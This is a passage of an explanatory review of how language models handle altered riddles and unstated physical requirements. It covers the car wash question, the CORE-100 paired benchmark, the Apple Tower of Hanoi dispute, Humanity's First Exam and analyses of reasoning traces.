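Presence was the hardest kind of requirement, though scores ranged from 29% for Llama 4 Scout to 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *BrainBench* (2026), a set of 100 brainteasers by Yuzhe Tang, has a similar result, although it doesn't include paired versions of its questions. Questions with an unstated physical requirement tied for its hardest category, with 40% of answers right.

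Presence is harder, possibly because the other requirements often concern something the question already draws attention to. Anyone deciding how to move a sofa has to think about the sofa. The car wash question asks how the person will travel, so it's easy to overlook that the car has to get there too. This is only a guess, because Li and colleagues didn't test the cause.

The models also did better when the misleading cue was weaker, as the surface-cue account predicts. For 19 scenarios, Li and colleagues wrote versions with strong, medium and weak cues. In the car wash scenario, the cues were distances of 50 metres, a ten-minute walk and 2 miles. The models got 70% right with the strong cue, 76% with the medium one and 84% with the weak one.

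HOB is less useful for comparing the two versions of a question. The versions differ in length by about ten words on average, and switching from washing a car to collecting a gift card means rewriting most of the sentence. A model might respond to any of these differences, so Li and colleagues use HOB only to show how widespread the failures are.

### One hundred closely matched pairs

CORE-100 corrects this. The two versions of each question differ by one fact and by at most two words in length. Li and colleagues paid 22 people to help check the questions. They kept a pair only if at least four in five raters agreed on an action for each version and that action differed between the versions. Two auditors also had to agree that only the intended fact had changed.

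In July 2026, Li and colleagues asked ten models each question seven times. The models chose between two actions, and a program read their choices. The last column of the table gives $p_A$ for the 16 scenarios in which something must be present.

| Model | $p_A$ | $p_R$ | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy | $p_A$, presence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
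| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
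| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.28 |

Every model scores higher on Active questions alone than on both versions combined. The ranking changes too. Opus 4.6 comes first on Active questions but fourth on balanced accuracy, while DeepSeek R1 moves from fifth to second. With only 100 scenarios, though, the top five are too close to rank with confidence.

Models missed requirements mainly when something had to be present. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, for example, they chose driving only 46% of the time on average. They acted on requirements that weren't there about equally often across all five kinds. Some models make both mistakes, including GPT-5.4, which chooses to walk to the tyre shop without the car in some scenarios and takes unnecessary precautions in others.

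These mistakes were mostly consistent. Li and colleagues took each model's most common choice for each version of a question. GPT-5.4 switched correctly in 63 pairs. In 29 it over-applied the requirement, choosing the action it calls for both times, and in 8 it chose the other action both times. Opus 4.6 switched correctly in 81 pairs and over-applied the requirement in the other 19. Only one model had a scenario with no clear favourite. So a low selectivity score usually means that a model consistently gets particular scenarios wrong, not that it guesses on all of them.

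The best models' selectivity is close to the human raters' 0.87, but the human score is inflated because the raters' own choices determined both which answers counted as right and which pairs stayed in the test. Scenarios that divided the raters mostly dropped out. A fair comparison would need new raters.

CORE-100 is more relevant to thinking models than the distance sweeps are, because Li and colleagues ran it with each provider's default reasoning settings and let the models write up to 4,096 tokens. With those settings, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write traces, while Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Scout don't. The results can't isolate the effect of thinking, because the models differ in many other ways and Li and colleagues didn't vary the amount of reasoning. But they show that models can still miss requirements and over-apply them when thinking is on. R1 chose the wrong action for about 15%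 of the Active presence questions and 12% of the Removed questions.

### Asking the model to state the task

Jo looked for a prompt that would fix the car wash failure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed every trial when given only the question, and did no better when Jo told it to act as an expert adviser. When Jo also asked it to work through the Situation, Task, Action and Result (STAR, a job interview format), it got 17 of 20 trials right.

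Supplying the missing facts helped less. When Jo told the model that the user was at home with her Honda Civic parked in the driveway, but didn't ask for the four steps, the model got 6 of 20 right. A difference this large would rarely occur by chance.

Jo attributes the improvement to the Task step. In all 17 correct answers, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash or something similar, while in the three wrong answers it described the task in terms of the person. Writing that the car needs to get there could plausibly have steered the rest of the answer, but a model already leaning towards driving might also have been more likely to write about the car.

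Combining the four steps with the facts about the user gave 19 correct answers out of 20, and adding background about a recent road trip gave 20. Jo credits the facts with 10 percentage points and the background with 5, but these gains are two answers and one answer, which could easily be luck.

In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) then tested the prompt on Claude Sonnet 4.6. On its own, the ten-line prompt produced 20 correct answers out of 20, and 100 out of 100 in a further check. Jo also put the same four steps inside the prompt of InterviewMate, a product that coaches people during job interviews. That prompt, which is more than 60 lines long, produced no correct answers out of 20 with one candidate's profile and 6 with another.

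Jo's explanation is that instructions such as "Lead with specifics" make the model give its conclusion before working through the steps. In a separate manual test, the model began its answer with "Short answer: Walk", then worked through the four steps, noted that the car had to be there, and ended by telling the user to drive. This example fits the explanation, but in the main experiment's condition with no correct answers, none of the 20 responses mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. If the model had only reasoned too late, some responses should have mentioned it. The long prompt also told the model to play a job candidate and limited the length of its answers, and Jo didn't test these instructions separately.

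The other InterviewMate condition shows why the answer "drive" is ambiguous. By Jo's automatic check, only two of its six correct answers mentioned the requirement. The other four may have been right for some other reason, or the check may have missed an unusual wording.

The follow-up also didn't test Sonnet 4.6 without the four steps. The newer model might have answered perfectly without them, so its 100% score doesn't show that the steps still made a difference. Neither study appears to have used thinking. Jo notes that setting a temperature switched thinking off for Sonnet 4.6, and the earlier study also set one. Both studies therefore concern reasoning that the model writes in its final answer, not in a trace.

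### Prompts under paired scoring

Jo asked about going to the car wash only when the car was needed there. A prompt that makes a model say "drive" more often would improve the model's score, even if it also made the model say "drive" more often when the user only wanted a gift card. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* reports that short instructions helped models reject impossible tasks, but it includes no possible tasks, so it doesn't show whether the instructions also made models reject those.

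Li and colleagues gave four models both versions of the CORE-100 questions and asked them to think step by step, to list the conditions the goal requires, or to break the goal into steps and resources. Of the 12 comparisons they had announced in advance, only one showed a statistically significant improvement after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Breaking down the goal raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.04, from an already high level. Six of the 12 estimates were negative.

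The models were also told to imagine that the most important resource or place in the question was unavailable. R1 then over-applied requirements much more often on Removed questions, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53. Its accuracy on Active questions hardly changed, so a test with only those questions would have missed the harm.

Asking for a list of conditions raised GPT-5.4's $p_R$ by 0.05 but its $p_A$ by only 0.004. Li and colleagues attribute the small gain to GPT-5.4 already being near the maximum on Active questions. That is hard to reconcile with the $p_A$ of 0.92 in their main results, which leaves room for a gain 20 times as large. All four prompts also raised $p_A$ by exactly 0.004. The comparison may have used a different baseline, so this result deserves some caution.

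Overall scores can mislead even when a test includes both versions. On HOB, asking Llama 4 Scout to list conditions raised the share of questions it got right in all ten tries from 51.2% to 57.8%. But the share fell from 66.9% to 57.0% on Active questions, where the prompt was supposed to help, so the overall gain came from Removed questions. The same prompt improved GPT-5.4's results on both kinds of question by more than 10 points.

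These findings don't rule out the improvement Jo reported. Li and colleagues didn't test the STAR format, and most of their models already answered most Active questions correctly, while Sonnet 4.5 started from zero on Jo's question and had much more room to improve. But its score of 17 out of 20 shows only that the prompt usually produced the right answer to one question. Running the same prompt on the gift-card version would test whether it made the model more selective.

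### Errors added by the grader

A grader can also make a model look less selective than it is. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 CORE-100 answers that a program had already scored. When GPT-5.4 saw only the question, the right answer and the response, it agreed with the program every time. They then also gave it the Active description of the requirement, even for Removed questions. It still agreed on all 360 answers to the other questions, but it marked 95 of the 96 correct answers to Removed questions as wrong.

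This matters for a companion study by three of the same researchers, *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026), which used an earlier set of 100 scenarios and Qwen3-32B as the only judge. The researchers tested the same four prompts on ten models, and each prompt widened the average gap between Active and Removed accuracy by more than 0.4. In CORE-100, the three ordinary prompts never raised $p_R$ by more than 0.05. The judge may not fully explain this difference, because the scenarios and answer formats also differed.

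The companion study reports a similar jump for four models given a thinking budget. DeepSeek-R1's gap, for example, rose from 0.09 to 0.66. But R1 is a thinking model that writes a trace anyway, so the budget is unlikely to have caused such a large rise. In CORE-100, where a program read its choices, R1 got 88% of Removed questions right. Until someone regrades the companion study's answers, its large figures are weak evidence that thinking makes models over-apply requirements.

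### Which accounts fit

The surface-cue account can't explain why most models in CORE-100 switched correctly on well over half the pairs. Yet even the best model failed on 12 pairs, usually in the same way on every attempt, which is hard to explain if models reliably apply a general procedure. The account that fits best is that models follow surface cues on some questions and apply a general procedure on others. Unlike in the earlier puzzle studies, this account can also help predict where models will fail, based on the kind of requirement.

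Some evidence also supports the unused-knowledge account. Adding a clause that stated the requirement, rather than an irrelevant clause of similar length, raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 16 percentage points. GPT-OSS-120B gained 12 points and Qwen3-32B gained 11. This shows that the models can use the fact when it is given, but not that they would have known it otherwise. Jo's follow-up question is slightly better evidence because it supplies no new fact, though it strongly suggests that the first answer was wrong. When Jo asked Sonnet 4.5 "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?", the model corrected 19 of its 20 wrong answers to the bare question.

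None of the accounts clearly predicted that models would act on requirements that were absent. The surface-cue account can explain this if the form of the question is itself a cue, since a question that looks like a trick may make the less obvious answer more likely. Caution would explain the behaviour equally well.

Li and colleagues describe how the answers depend on the cue and the requirement, and state that this doesn't identify the mechanism inside the models. Li, Krishnan and Padman went further and trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether the model had been given the Active or the Removed version. It was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. They conclude that the models know the requirement but often don't use it. But the two versions also differ in wording, so the classifier may have picked up typical differences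 in phrasing rather than knowledge of the requirement.

They also copied internal activity from a run in which the question stated the requirement into a run in which it didn't. In Qwen3-14B, this raised the odds of the right answer from about 4:1 to more than 2,000:1, with little effect on Removed questions. In GPT-OSS-20B, it had almost no effect. This suggests that the requirement can influence Qwen3-14B's answer through the copied activity, but one success and one failure don't support a general claim about language models. They took all these measurements at the last token of the prompt, before either model could have written a trace.

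## Whether thinking helps: the same puzzles with thinking on and off

The most direct way to find out what a trace adds is to give one model the same riddles with thinking on and with thinking off. If the model needs the trace to notice a changed word or bring up a missing fact, its score should be higher with thinking on. So far, thinking clearly helps on puzzles that take a moderate number of steps, but the gains are small or absent on altered riddles, which often take only one or two.

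### Riddles with and without a trace

RoR-Bench, the set of altered Chinese problems, is the cleanest comparison on riddles because Yan and colleagues tested two models with thinking on and off and asked every question five times. The other comparisons use related models, which may differ in more than thinking, or run each question only once.

| Test | Models | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
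| RoR-Bench, altered problems | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.8% | 25.1% |
| RoR-Bench, altered problems | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.4% | 23.8% |
| 64 unpuzzles | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 53% | 36% |
| Car wash, 50 metres | Grok 4.1, non-reasoning and reasoning | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Car wash, 50 metres | Kimi K2 Instruct and Thinking | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Car wash, 50 metres | Sonar Pro and Sonar Reasoning Pro | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
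| Car wash, 100 feet | GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5, one run each | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

The large gains are all on the car wash question. That may be because the model can use its trace to bring up the missing fact, whereas an altered riddle already contains everything the model needs. But the models in the car wash rows are also newer than those in the other rows, so better training may explain the difference more than the kind of riddle does.

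The unpuzzle row comes from Malek and colleagues, whose unpuzzles are famous puzzles made trivial. On the original puzzles, Gemini 2.0 Flash and its thinking version did equally well (67% and 66%). On the trivial versions, the thinking model solved about 11 fewer of the 64. It also did worse when those puzzles had new wording (48% against 70%), and the new wording helped it by 12 points, compared with 17 for the ordinary model. The reworded set favoured the ordinary model, which had written some of the puzzles, but nothing here suggests that the thinking model did worse because the famous wording misled it more.

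Malek and colleagues write that thinking models, including Flash Thinking, did better than the rest on unpuzzles. On the full set of 97, this is true of o1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, but Flash Thinking did not do better than its non-thinking counterpart. Those two are the only closely related pair of thinking and non-thinking models in the study.

The same two models also had to judge which of four assignments made a logical formula true. Thinking hurt on the least nested formulas, helped on more deeply nested ones and made little difference on the deepest. With formulas nested up to four levels deep, the ordinary model got 90% right and the thinking model 70%. At eight levels, the ordinary model got 27% and the thinking model 45%. At twelve levels, they got 32% and 38%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

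### Apple's adjustable puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, June 2025) reported a similar pattern and set off a long public argument. The paper used four puzzles that could be made larger without changing the rules.

In the Tower of Hanoi, $N$ discs of different sizes sit on one of three pegs, largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes $2^N - 1$ moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves. In Checker Jumping, $N$ red and $N$ blue checkers face each other across one empty space and have to swap sides, which takes $(N+1)^2 - 1$ moves. In Blocks World, the solver has to find the fewest moves that turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another.

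River Crossing resembles the wolf-and-goat puzzle. $N$ actors and their $N$ agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. With three pairs and a boat for two, the solution takes 11 crossings.

The models had to list every move, and a program checked each one against the rules. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size and up to 64,000 tokens. The main comparisons were between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, a non-thinking model with the same underlying network.

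The results depended on the size of the puzzle. On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the thinking models or better, and used far fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the thinking models did better. Their scores collapsed only at larger sizes than the ordinary models' did, but on the largest puzzles both kinds scored zero or close to it.

The thinking models' advantage on medium-sized puzzles could have come simply from writing more. To test this, Shojaee and colleagues let the ordinary models use the same number of tokens on extra attempts, and counted a puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeded. This is generous to the ordinary models, since a user wouldn't know which attempt to trust. The thinking models still did better on these puzzles, so a long trace achieved something there that many short attempts did not. On MATH-500, a well-known set of maths problems, the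 same allowance made the two kinds of model about equal.

### Thinking too much and too little

On small puzzles, thinking brings little benefit for the extra text it produces. This is an example of what researchers call overthinking, in which a model keeps writing after it has found the answer. Because Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full trace, Shojaee and colleagues could extract and check every complete solution it tried. On easy puzzles, the model often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. With one to four discs, solutions became less accurate later in the trace, while with five to seven they became slightly more accurate. With eight or more discs, hardly any solutions were correct at any point.

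The prompt probably made the traces longer, since it told models to write out the full list of moves for every solution they considered. Overthinking also wastes tokens without necessarily lowering accuracy, because a model can move on from its first solution and still return to it in the final answer.

A long reasoning trace also doesn't guarantee that a model will check whether a problem makes sense. Thinking models rarely identified the unsolvable problems in RoR-Bench, and GPT-4.5, which doesn't produce a trace, did about as well on them as o1.

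On Apple's puzzles, the models' reasoning traces grew longer as the puzzles got larger, until accuracy was about to collapse. Then, surprisingly, the traces got shorter, although the models had plenty of tokens left. The drop in length was steepest for o3-mini and milder for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Shojaee and colleagues interpreted this as a basic limit on what thinking can achieve. A more practical explanation is that the models had learned to avoid very long outputs. A third is that a model writes less when it has no promising approach to pursue. We can't determine which explanation is right from token counts, so a short trace doesn't show that the model judged the puzzle too hard for it to solve.

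### Output limits and impossible crossings

The best-known reply was *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). Alex Lawsen credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. Malek and colleagues note that he first published it as a joke, but they consider some of its criticisms legitimate. Lawsen argues that the Apple tests didn't "distinguish reasoning from typing", since a model may have a correct method for solving a puzzle but be unable to print thousands of moves.

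If writing one move takes ten tokens, a solution for eight discs, which has 255 moves, takes about 2,550 of the 64,000 tokens available. A solution for twelve discs has 4,095 moves and takes about 41,000 tokens, so writing it in both the trace and the final answer, as the prompt required, would exceed the limit. Running out of tokens could therefore explain failures at around twelve discs and above, but the models were already collapsing at seven or eight.

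The position of the first mistake supports this, because models went wrong long before they could have run out of tokens. With eight discs, they typically made their first illegal move around move 40, and with ten discs, within the first 100 of 1,023 moves.

Lawsen's second objection was more damaging. A River Crossing puzzle with a boat for $k$ people has a solution only if

$$k \ge 4 \quad \text{or} \quad N \le 2k - 1$$

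With a three-seat boat, the puzzle can be solved for at most five pairs. The June version of the Apple paper kept three seats but went beyond five pairs, so it marked models as failing puzzles that have no solution. A model that correctly said so would also have scored zero.

Shojaee and colleagues responded in a revised preprint, dropping Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than twelve discs and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They wrote that River Crossing's dynamics "shift considerably" at those sizes, which understates the problem. They also argued that the mistake didn't affect their conclusion, because most models were already failing with three pairs.

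Lawsen also recommends accepting solutions in other forms, such as a short program that prints the moves. The Apple team rejects this because programs for these puzzles are common in training text, so a model could recall one without understanding the problem. Both positions have merit, since a correct program might be recalled and a mistake in a list of 255 moves might be only a slip.

Shojaee and colleagues still reported the three ranges and the falling effort in the version they presented at NeurIPS later in 2025. They added another pair of models, the Qwen team's QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B, and explained that they analyzed only answers in the requested format. They would then presumably have excluded an answer that described the pattern instead of listing the moves, rather than counting it as a failure.

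The claims in the conference version are also slightly milder. Accuracy falls to "near-zero" rather than the preprint's "zero". The preprint's abstract ends with questions about the models' "true reasoning capabilities", while the questions in the conference version are about the nature of those capabilities.

### Rerunning the disputed puzzles

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a thinking model. To deal with output length, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached. They ran ten trials at each size from three to ten discs.

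The model still failed consistently from about eight discs. Its traces also got shorter on the largest towers, even when measured per request, so the shortening doesn't seem to depend on having to print a long list. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and began to struggle at four discs. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without finishing.

This is good evidence against output length as the main cause, though the test isn't perfect. Restarting from the middle of a game forces the model to work out where it is in the solution, which it wouldn't have to do when writing one continuous list. A single bad move in any request also made the whole trial a failure, so splitting up the task didn't stop small errors from adding up.

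On River Crossing the result was very different. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only puzzles with a solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. That sounds more impressive than it is. Two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back, and repeating this gets everyone over in

$$2 \times 98 + 1 = 197$$

crossings. No actor is ever apart from his or her agent, so the rule never causes trouble. The hardest puzzle was much smaller, with five pairs and a boat for three, where this trick isn't available because two pairs don't fit in the boat.

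The rerun also weakens the Apple team's defence. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with two-seat boat puzzles, which can have at most three pairs, although the models the Apple team tested had mostly failed with three pairs. That failure was therefore not common to all thinking models.

The evidence for the Tower of Hanoi collapse is stronger, because the collapse begins well within the output limit and appeared again in a different model with a different procedure. But all of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so we cannot use the size at which they failed to predict where the models of late 2026 would fail. A collapse at some size also does not establish that the limit is fundamental, as the success with 100 pairs shows.

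### Slips and misreadings

The Tower of Hanoi and the car wash question are both supposed to reveal whether a model reasons, but models fail them in different ways. In a long puzzle, a model can understand the task, choose a sound method and then slip. If it gets each move right with probability $q$, independently of the others, its chance of completing $T$ moves is

$$P = q^T$$

| Discs | Moves | Success if 99% of moves are right | Success if 99.9% are right |
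|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% |

With a slip rate of 1%, the model solves most five-disc puzzles but fails nearly every eight-disc one, even though it is no worse at any single move. Its first mistake would also tend to come early, within the first 69 moves half the time, however long the full solution was. Early errors are therefore consistent with accumulating slips, though they are evidence against the model running out of tokens.

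But a constant slip rate doesn't fit all the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five discs, which requires a slip rate of roughly one in a thousand or less. At that rate it should have solved most eight-disc puzzles, but it solved hardly any. It also made its first mistake after move 100 with ten discs, but before move 50 with twelve. So the model became less reliable per move as the tower grew. Larger towers may be harder to keep track of, or the model may have remembered solutions for small towers, since those solutions are easy to find online.

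Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out random sampling as the cause of the failures by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most likely token. R1 then collapsed at eight discs. With ordinary sampling, it solved 18% of the eight-disc puzzles and collapsed at nine. This shows that random sampling isn't the main problem, but a model can also make mistakes when it always picks the most likely token. Each number of discs has only one starting position, so a temperature-zero test amounts to about one attempt per size.

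The Apple team also gave models the solution method in the prompt, but this didn't help with either the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping. They found this surprising, since following a method should be easier than discovering one. It is less surprising if the models already knew the method but struggled to carry it out. That is easy to believe for the Tower of Hanoi, but less so for Checker Jumping, which is less famous.

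Other tedious tasks have the same effect. Malek and colleagues found that o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were always right on logical formulas four levels deep with 16 basic propositions, but right only 35% of the time at twelve levels. The deeper formulas need more steps but no new ideas. One of their explanations is that a small chance of error at each step adds up.

An altered riddle, by contrast, can be very short. Taking one goat across a river needs one crossing, so errors have almost no room to accumulate. The formula above can't explain why a model would solve the original seven-crossing puzzle and then fail this one. The model misreads the question at the start, and every later step may follow correctly from that misreading, so more thinking helps only if the model goes back to the question.

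River Crossing with three pairs is harder to classify. Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually broke the rules after about four moves, but it could produce 100 correct moves of the Tower of Hanoi, so length can't be the reason it failed. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models have seen fewer examples of this puzzle online, which would fit the recall account. But each step also requires more checking, because a move that looks natural can leave an actor with the wrong agent.

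The Apple results therefore have limited relevance to riddles. They support the claim that thinking helps when a puzzle takes several steps and stops helping when it takes too many. They don't show whether a thinking model reads an unusual question correctly, because the puzzles had complete rules, plain wording and no familiar wrong answer that could be mistaken for the right one.

### Humanity's First Exam

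A Google benchmark, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), is closer to the questions people post online. It tested 18 models in November 2026 on 544 easy prompts, some with images. One prompt shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

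The prompts come in 136 families of four closely related versions each. The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. But on a stricter score, which requires a model to be consistent across a whole family, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The weakest of the 18 models scored below 20%.

Kelly and colleagues call the stricter score family pass⁴ and describe it as success across both repeated runs and related prompts. With four runs of each of four prompts, the natural reading is that a family counts only if all 16 answers are right:

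$$\text{family pass}^4 = \frac{1}{F} \sum_{f=1}^{F} \prod_{i=1}^{4} \prod_{j=1}^{4} c_{fij}$$

Here $F$ is the number of families, and $c_{fij}$ is 1 if the model answers prompt $i$ of family $f$ correctly on run $j$, and 0 otherwise. One wrong answer makes the product zero.

The published figures support this reading over a simpler one in which each prompt counts only once. If each prompt counted once, a model with 96% accuracy would average 0.16 errors per family. At most 16% of families could then contain an error, so the model would score at least 84%, or 82% after allowing for rounding. The lowest score among the top five is 80.5%, so repeated runs must count too.

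The family score depends on where the errors are as well as how many there are. For example, in a test with ten families, and therefore 160 answers, a model that gets five answers wrong has a single-attempt accuracy of 96.9%. Its family score is 50% if the errors fall in five different families, but 90% if they all fall in one.

The same reasoning shows that the top models' errors cluster. A model with 97% accuracy gets about 65 of the 2,176 answers wrong (16 answers for each of 136 families). If those errors fell at random, about 61% of families would have none ($0.97^{16}$). The actual average is 85.8%, which leaves about 19 families with three to four errors each. As in CORE-100, the models mostly have trouble with particular questions.

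Yet they don't fail those questions every time. The top five reached 100% on a more lenient score, which counts a question as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. Kelly and colleagues interpret the gap between the two scores as the difference between what a model can do and what it does reliably. That is reasonable for the neon sign, where five colours in order are hard to guess, but less convincing for questions with few possible answers. Guessing at random on a yes-or-no question gives a 94% chance of being right at least once in four attempts.

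The prompts also overrepresent easy questions that models get wrong. The team kept a first prompt for a family only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts. Over those 20 attempts, a question that every model gets right 95% of the time would have a 64% chance of qualifying. Reviewers then kept the prompts that people would find simple, relatable and shocking for a leading model to get wrong.

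Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* says that leading models have made significant progress on the benchmark over the past six months. But the team picked the first prompts in May and June 2026 because models of that time had failed them, so later models would probably score somewhat higher by luck alone. The progress may well be real, but a new set of questions would test it more fairly.

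Kelly and colleagues also found that extra thinking brought much larger gains on text and symbolic tasks than on visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. This is probably because a model can use its trace to rework what it has taken from a prompt, but can't easily use it to correct a mistake in seeing. In the neon sign question, for example, a model can check in its trace which letter comes third, but if it has mistaken a blue letter for a green one, writing more about the sign won't correct the mistake.

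The gain on text is encouraging for riddles, but it may not extend to the car wash question. That question would belong in the benchmark's category for common sense about the physical world, which has only four families, compared with 13 for following unusual instructions and eight for manipulating symbols by rule. Thinking could help a great deal with those last two kinds of task without helping a model answer the car wash question.

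## What traces say when a riddle goes wrong

Accuracy figures show how often a thinking model fails a riddle, but its visible trace gives some indication of where it goes wrong. The model may never mention the altered word, or it may mention it but find a reason to disregard it. It may reach the right answer and then give a different one, or run out of ideas and answer anyway. On the recall account, traces should mostly repeat the old solution, while on the unused-knowledge account, the crucial fact can appear in the trace without affecting the answer.

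### Missing the change

In the altered ant riddle from Phantom Recall, the riddle set by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, all three ants walk clockwise. One model answered as if each ant were equally likely to walk in either direction. It gave the original riddle's answer, 3/4, and never mentioned the stated direction. But this was the model's final answer, and any reasoning trace behind it could have mentioned the direction.

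To find where solutions go wrong, the team split 50 written solutions to altered puzzles into sentences and checked each sentence's premise and conclusion. The solutions came from five small models told to write out their steps. None was a thinking model, so the results concern ordinary step-by-step answers, not traces.

In about half the steps (46–51%, depending on the model), the model drew a correct conclusion from a correct premise, and another 17–19% only restated something. In 25–35%, the model reached a wrong conclusion because the premise or the inference was faulty. In fewer than 6%, a wrong premise happened to lead to a right conclusion.

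The most common problem among the faulty premises was too little evidence for the conclusion (24–27%). Another 18–22% distorted the puzzle's own facts, as in the ant answer, where the arithmetic after the coin toss is correct but uses the distorted facts. Mistakes carried forward from earlier steps accounted for 17–20%, and a single misreading can produce many of them.

These shares are rough. The team used GPT-4o to automate the rating, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the shares came from GPT-4o or the human raters. The human raters agreed with one another about 91% of the time, but GPT-4o agreed with them only 71% of the time. The team also told GPT-4o to judge each conclusion as if its premise were true, so it could label a valid step from a false premise as lucky, where a human rater would call it a failure.

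### Explaining the change away

*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes thinking models that register a condition and then override it. One example alters the rabbit puzzle behind the Fibonacci sequence, in which a pair of rabbits and its descendants keep breeding, giving 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 pairs. In the altered version, the first pair is "permanently infertile", so the number of pairs stays at one. A thinking model dismissed this reading as trivial, took the rabbits to be "temporarily infertile" and went back to the Fibonacci sequence.

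Another altered puzzle states that it is not a Tower of Hanoi problem. A model treated the statement as a typing mistake and solved the Tower of Hanoi. The model itself gave the misprint explanation here, although a whole statement warning against the usual solution is unlikely to be a typing mistake.

Jang and colleagues call this pattern "input distrust". They also describe models that switch between several readings of a plain question, and models that follow only part of their instructions. Their test set has 84 maths problems with an unusual condition added and 80 puzzles made trivial. They ran each question 16 times and used another model to check whether the first 15 paragraphs of each output reflected the question's conditions. The table shows the puzzle results for models that can run with thinking on or off.

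| Model | Conditions registered, off / on | Right when registered, off / on | Right overall, off / on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 84% / 96% | 74% / 38% | 68% / 37% |
| Qwen3-235B | 86% / 97% | 74% / 38% | 65% / 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89% / 80% | 80% / 66% | 73% / 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% / 94% | 70% / 69% | 66% / 66% |

With thinking on, the two Qwen models registered the conditions more often but used them correctly much less often. This is a much worse result for thinking than on RoR-Bench, where turning it on barely changed the scores. It also suggests that traces rarely miss the change entirely, at least in these puzzles. But a trace that merely copies out the question might count as registering its conditions, so the figures may overstate how much the models understood.

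There are other reasons for caution. The 80 puzzles use only ten basic ideas, so a model that mishandles a few of those ideas loses many points. The models with thinking off were also told to reason step by step, so the comparison is between a long trace and a shorter written solution. OpenAI's o4-mini registered the conditions in only 40% of runs, probably because OpenAI withholds the trace and the judge had little to read.

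Jang and colleagues also measured how far a trace drifted towards the original problem's solution. They split it into $p$ paragraphs and compared each paragraph $r_i$ with written solutions to the original and the modified problem:

$$\text{contamination} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{sim}(r_i, r_{\text{orig}}) > \text{sim}(r_i, r_{\text{mod}})\right]$$

Here $\text{sim}$ measures similarity in meaning, and the bracket counts as 1 when the paragraph is closer to the original solution. Accuracy hardly changed until about 40% of the paragraphs were closer to the original, and then it fell sharply. In wrong solutions, the share of these paragraphs grew as the trace went on. A paragraph that mentions the original solution to reject it can also count as contamination, which may be why small amounts had little effect on accuracy.

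When the team then forced Qwen3-32B to answer after 2,000 tokens, its score on altered AIME problems rose from 30% to 51%, but its score on the original problems fell from 73% to 29%. Longer traces apparently helped the model solve the original problems but also led it to dismiss the unusual conditions in the altered ones. Telling the model that the problem contained no typos helped less, raising its score on the altered problems to between 36% and 43%, depending on the wording.

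### Giving up and answering anyway

Some traces end without any answer the model accepts. *PhD Knowledge Not Required* (Wu, Lucchetti and colleagues, 2025) introduces ReasoningWeekly, a collection of 594 puzzles from the Sunday Puzzle on the American radio network NPR. The puzzles require only general knowledge but are hard for people too, so they are not adversarial riddles. A model usually has to search for a word or name that fits several conditions.

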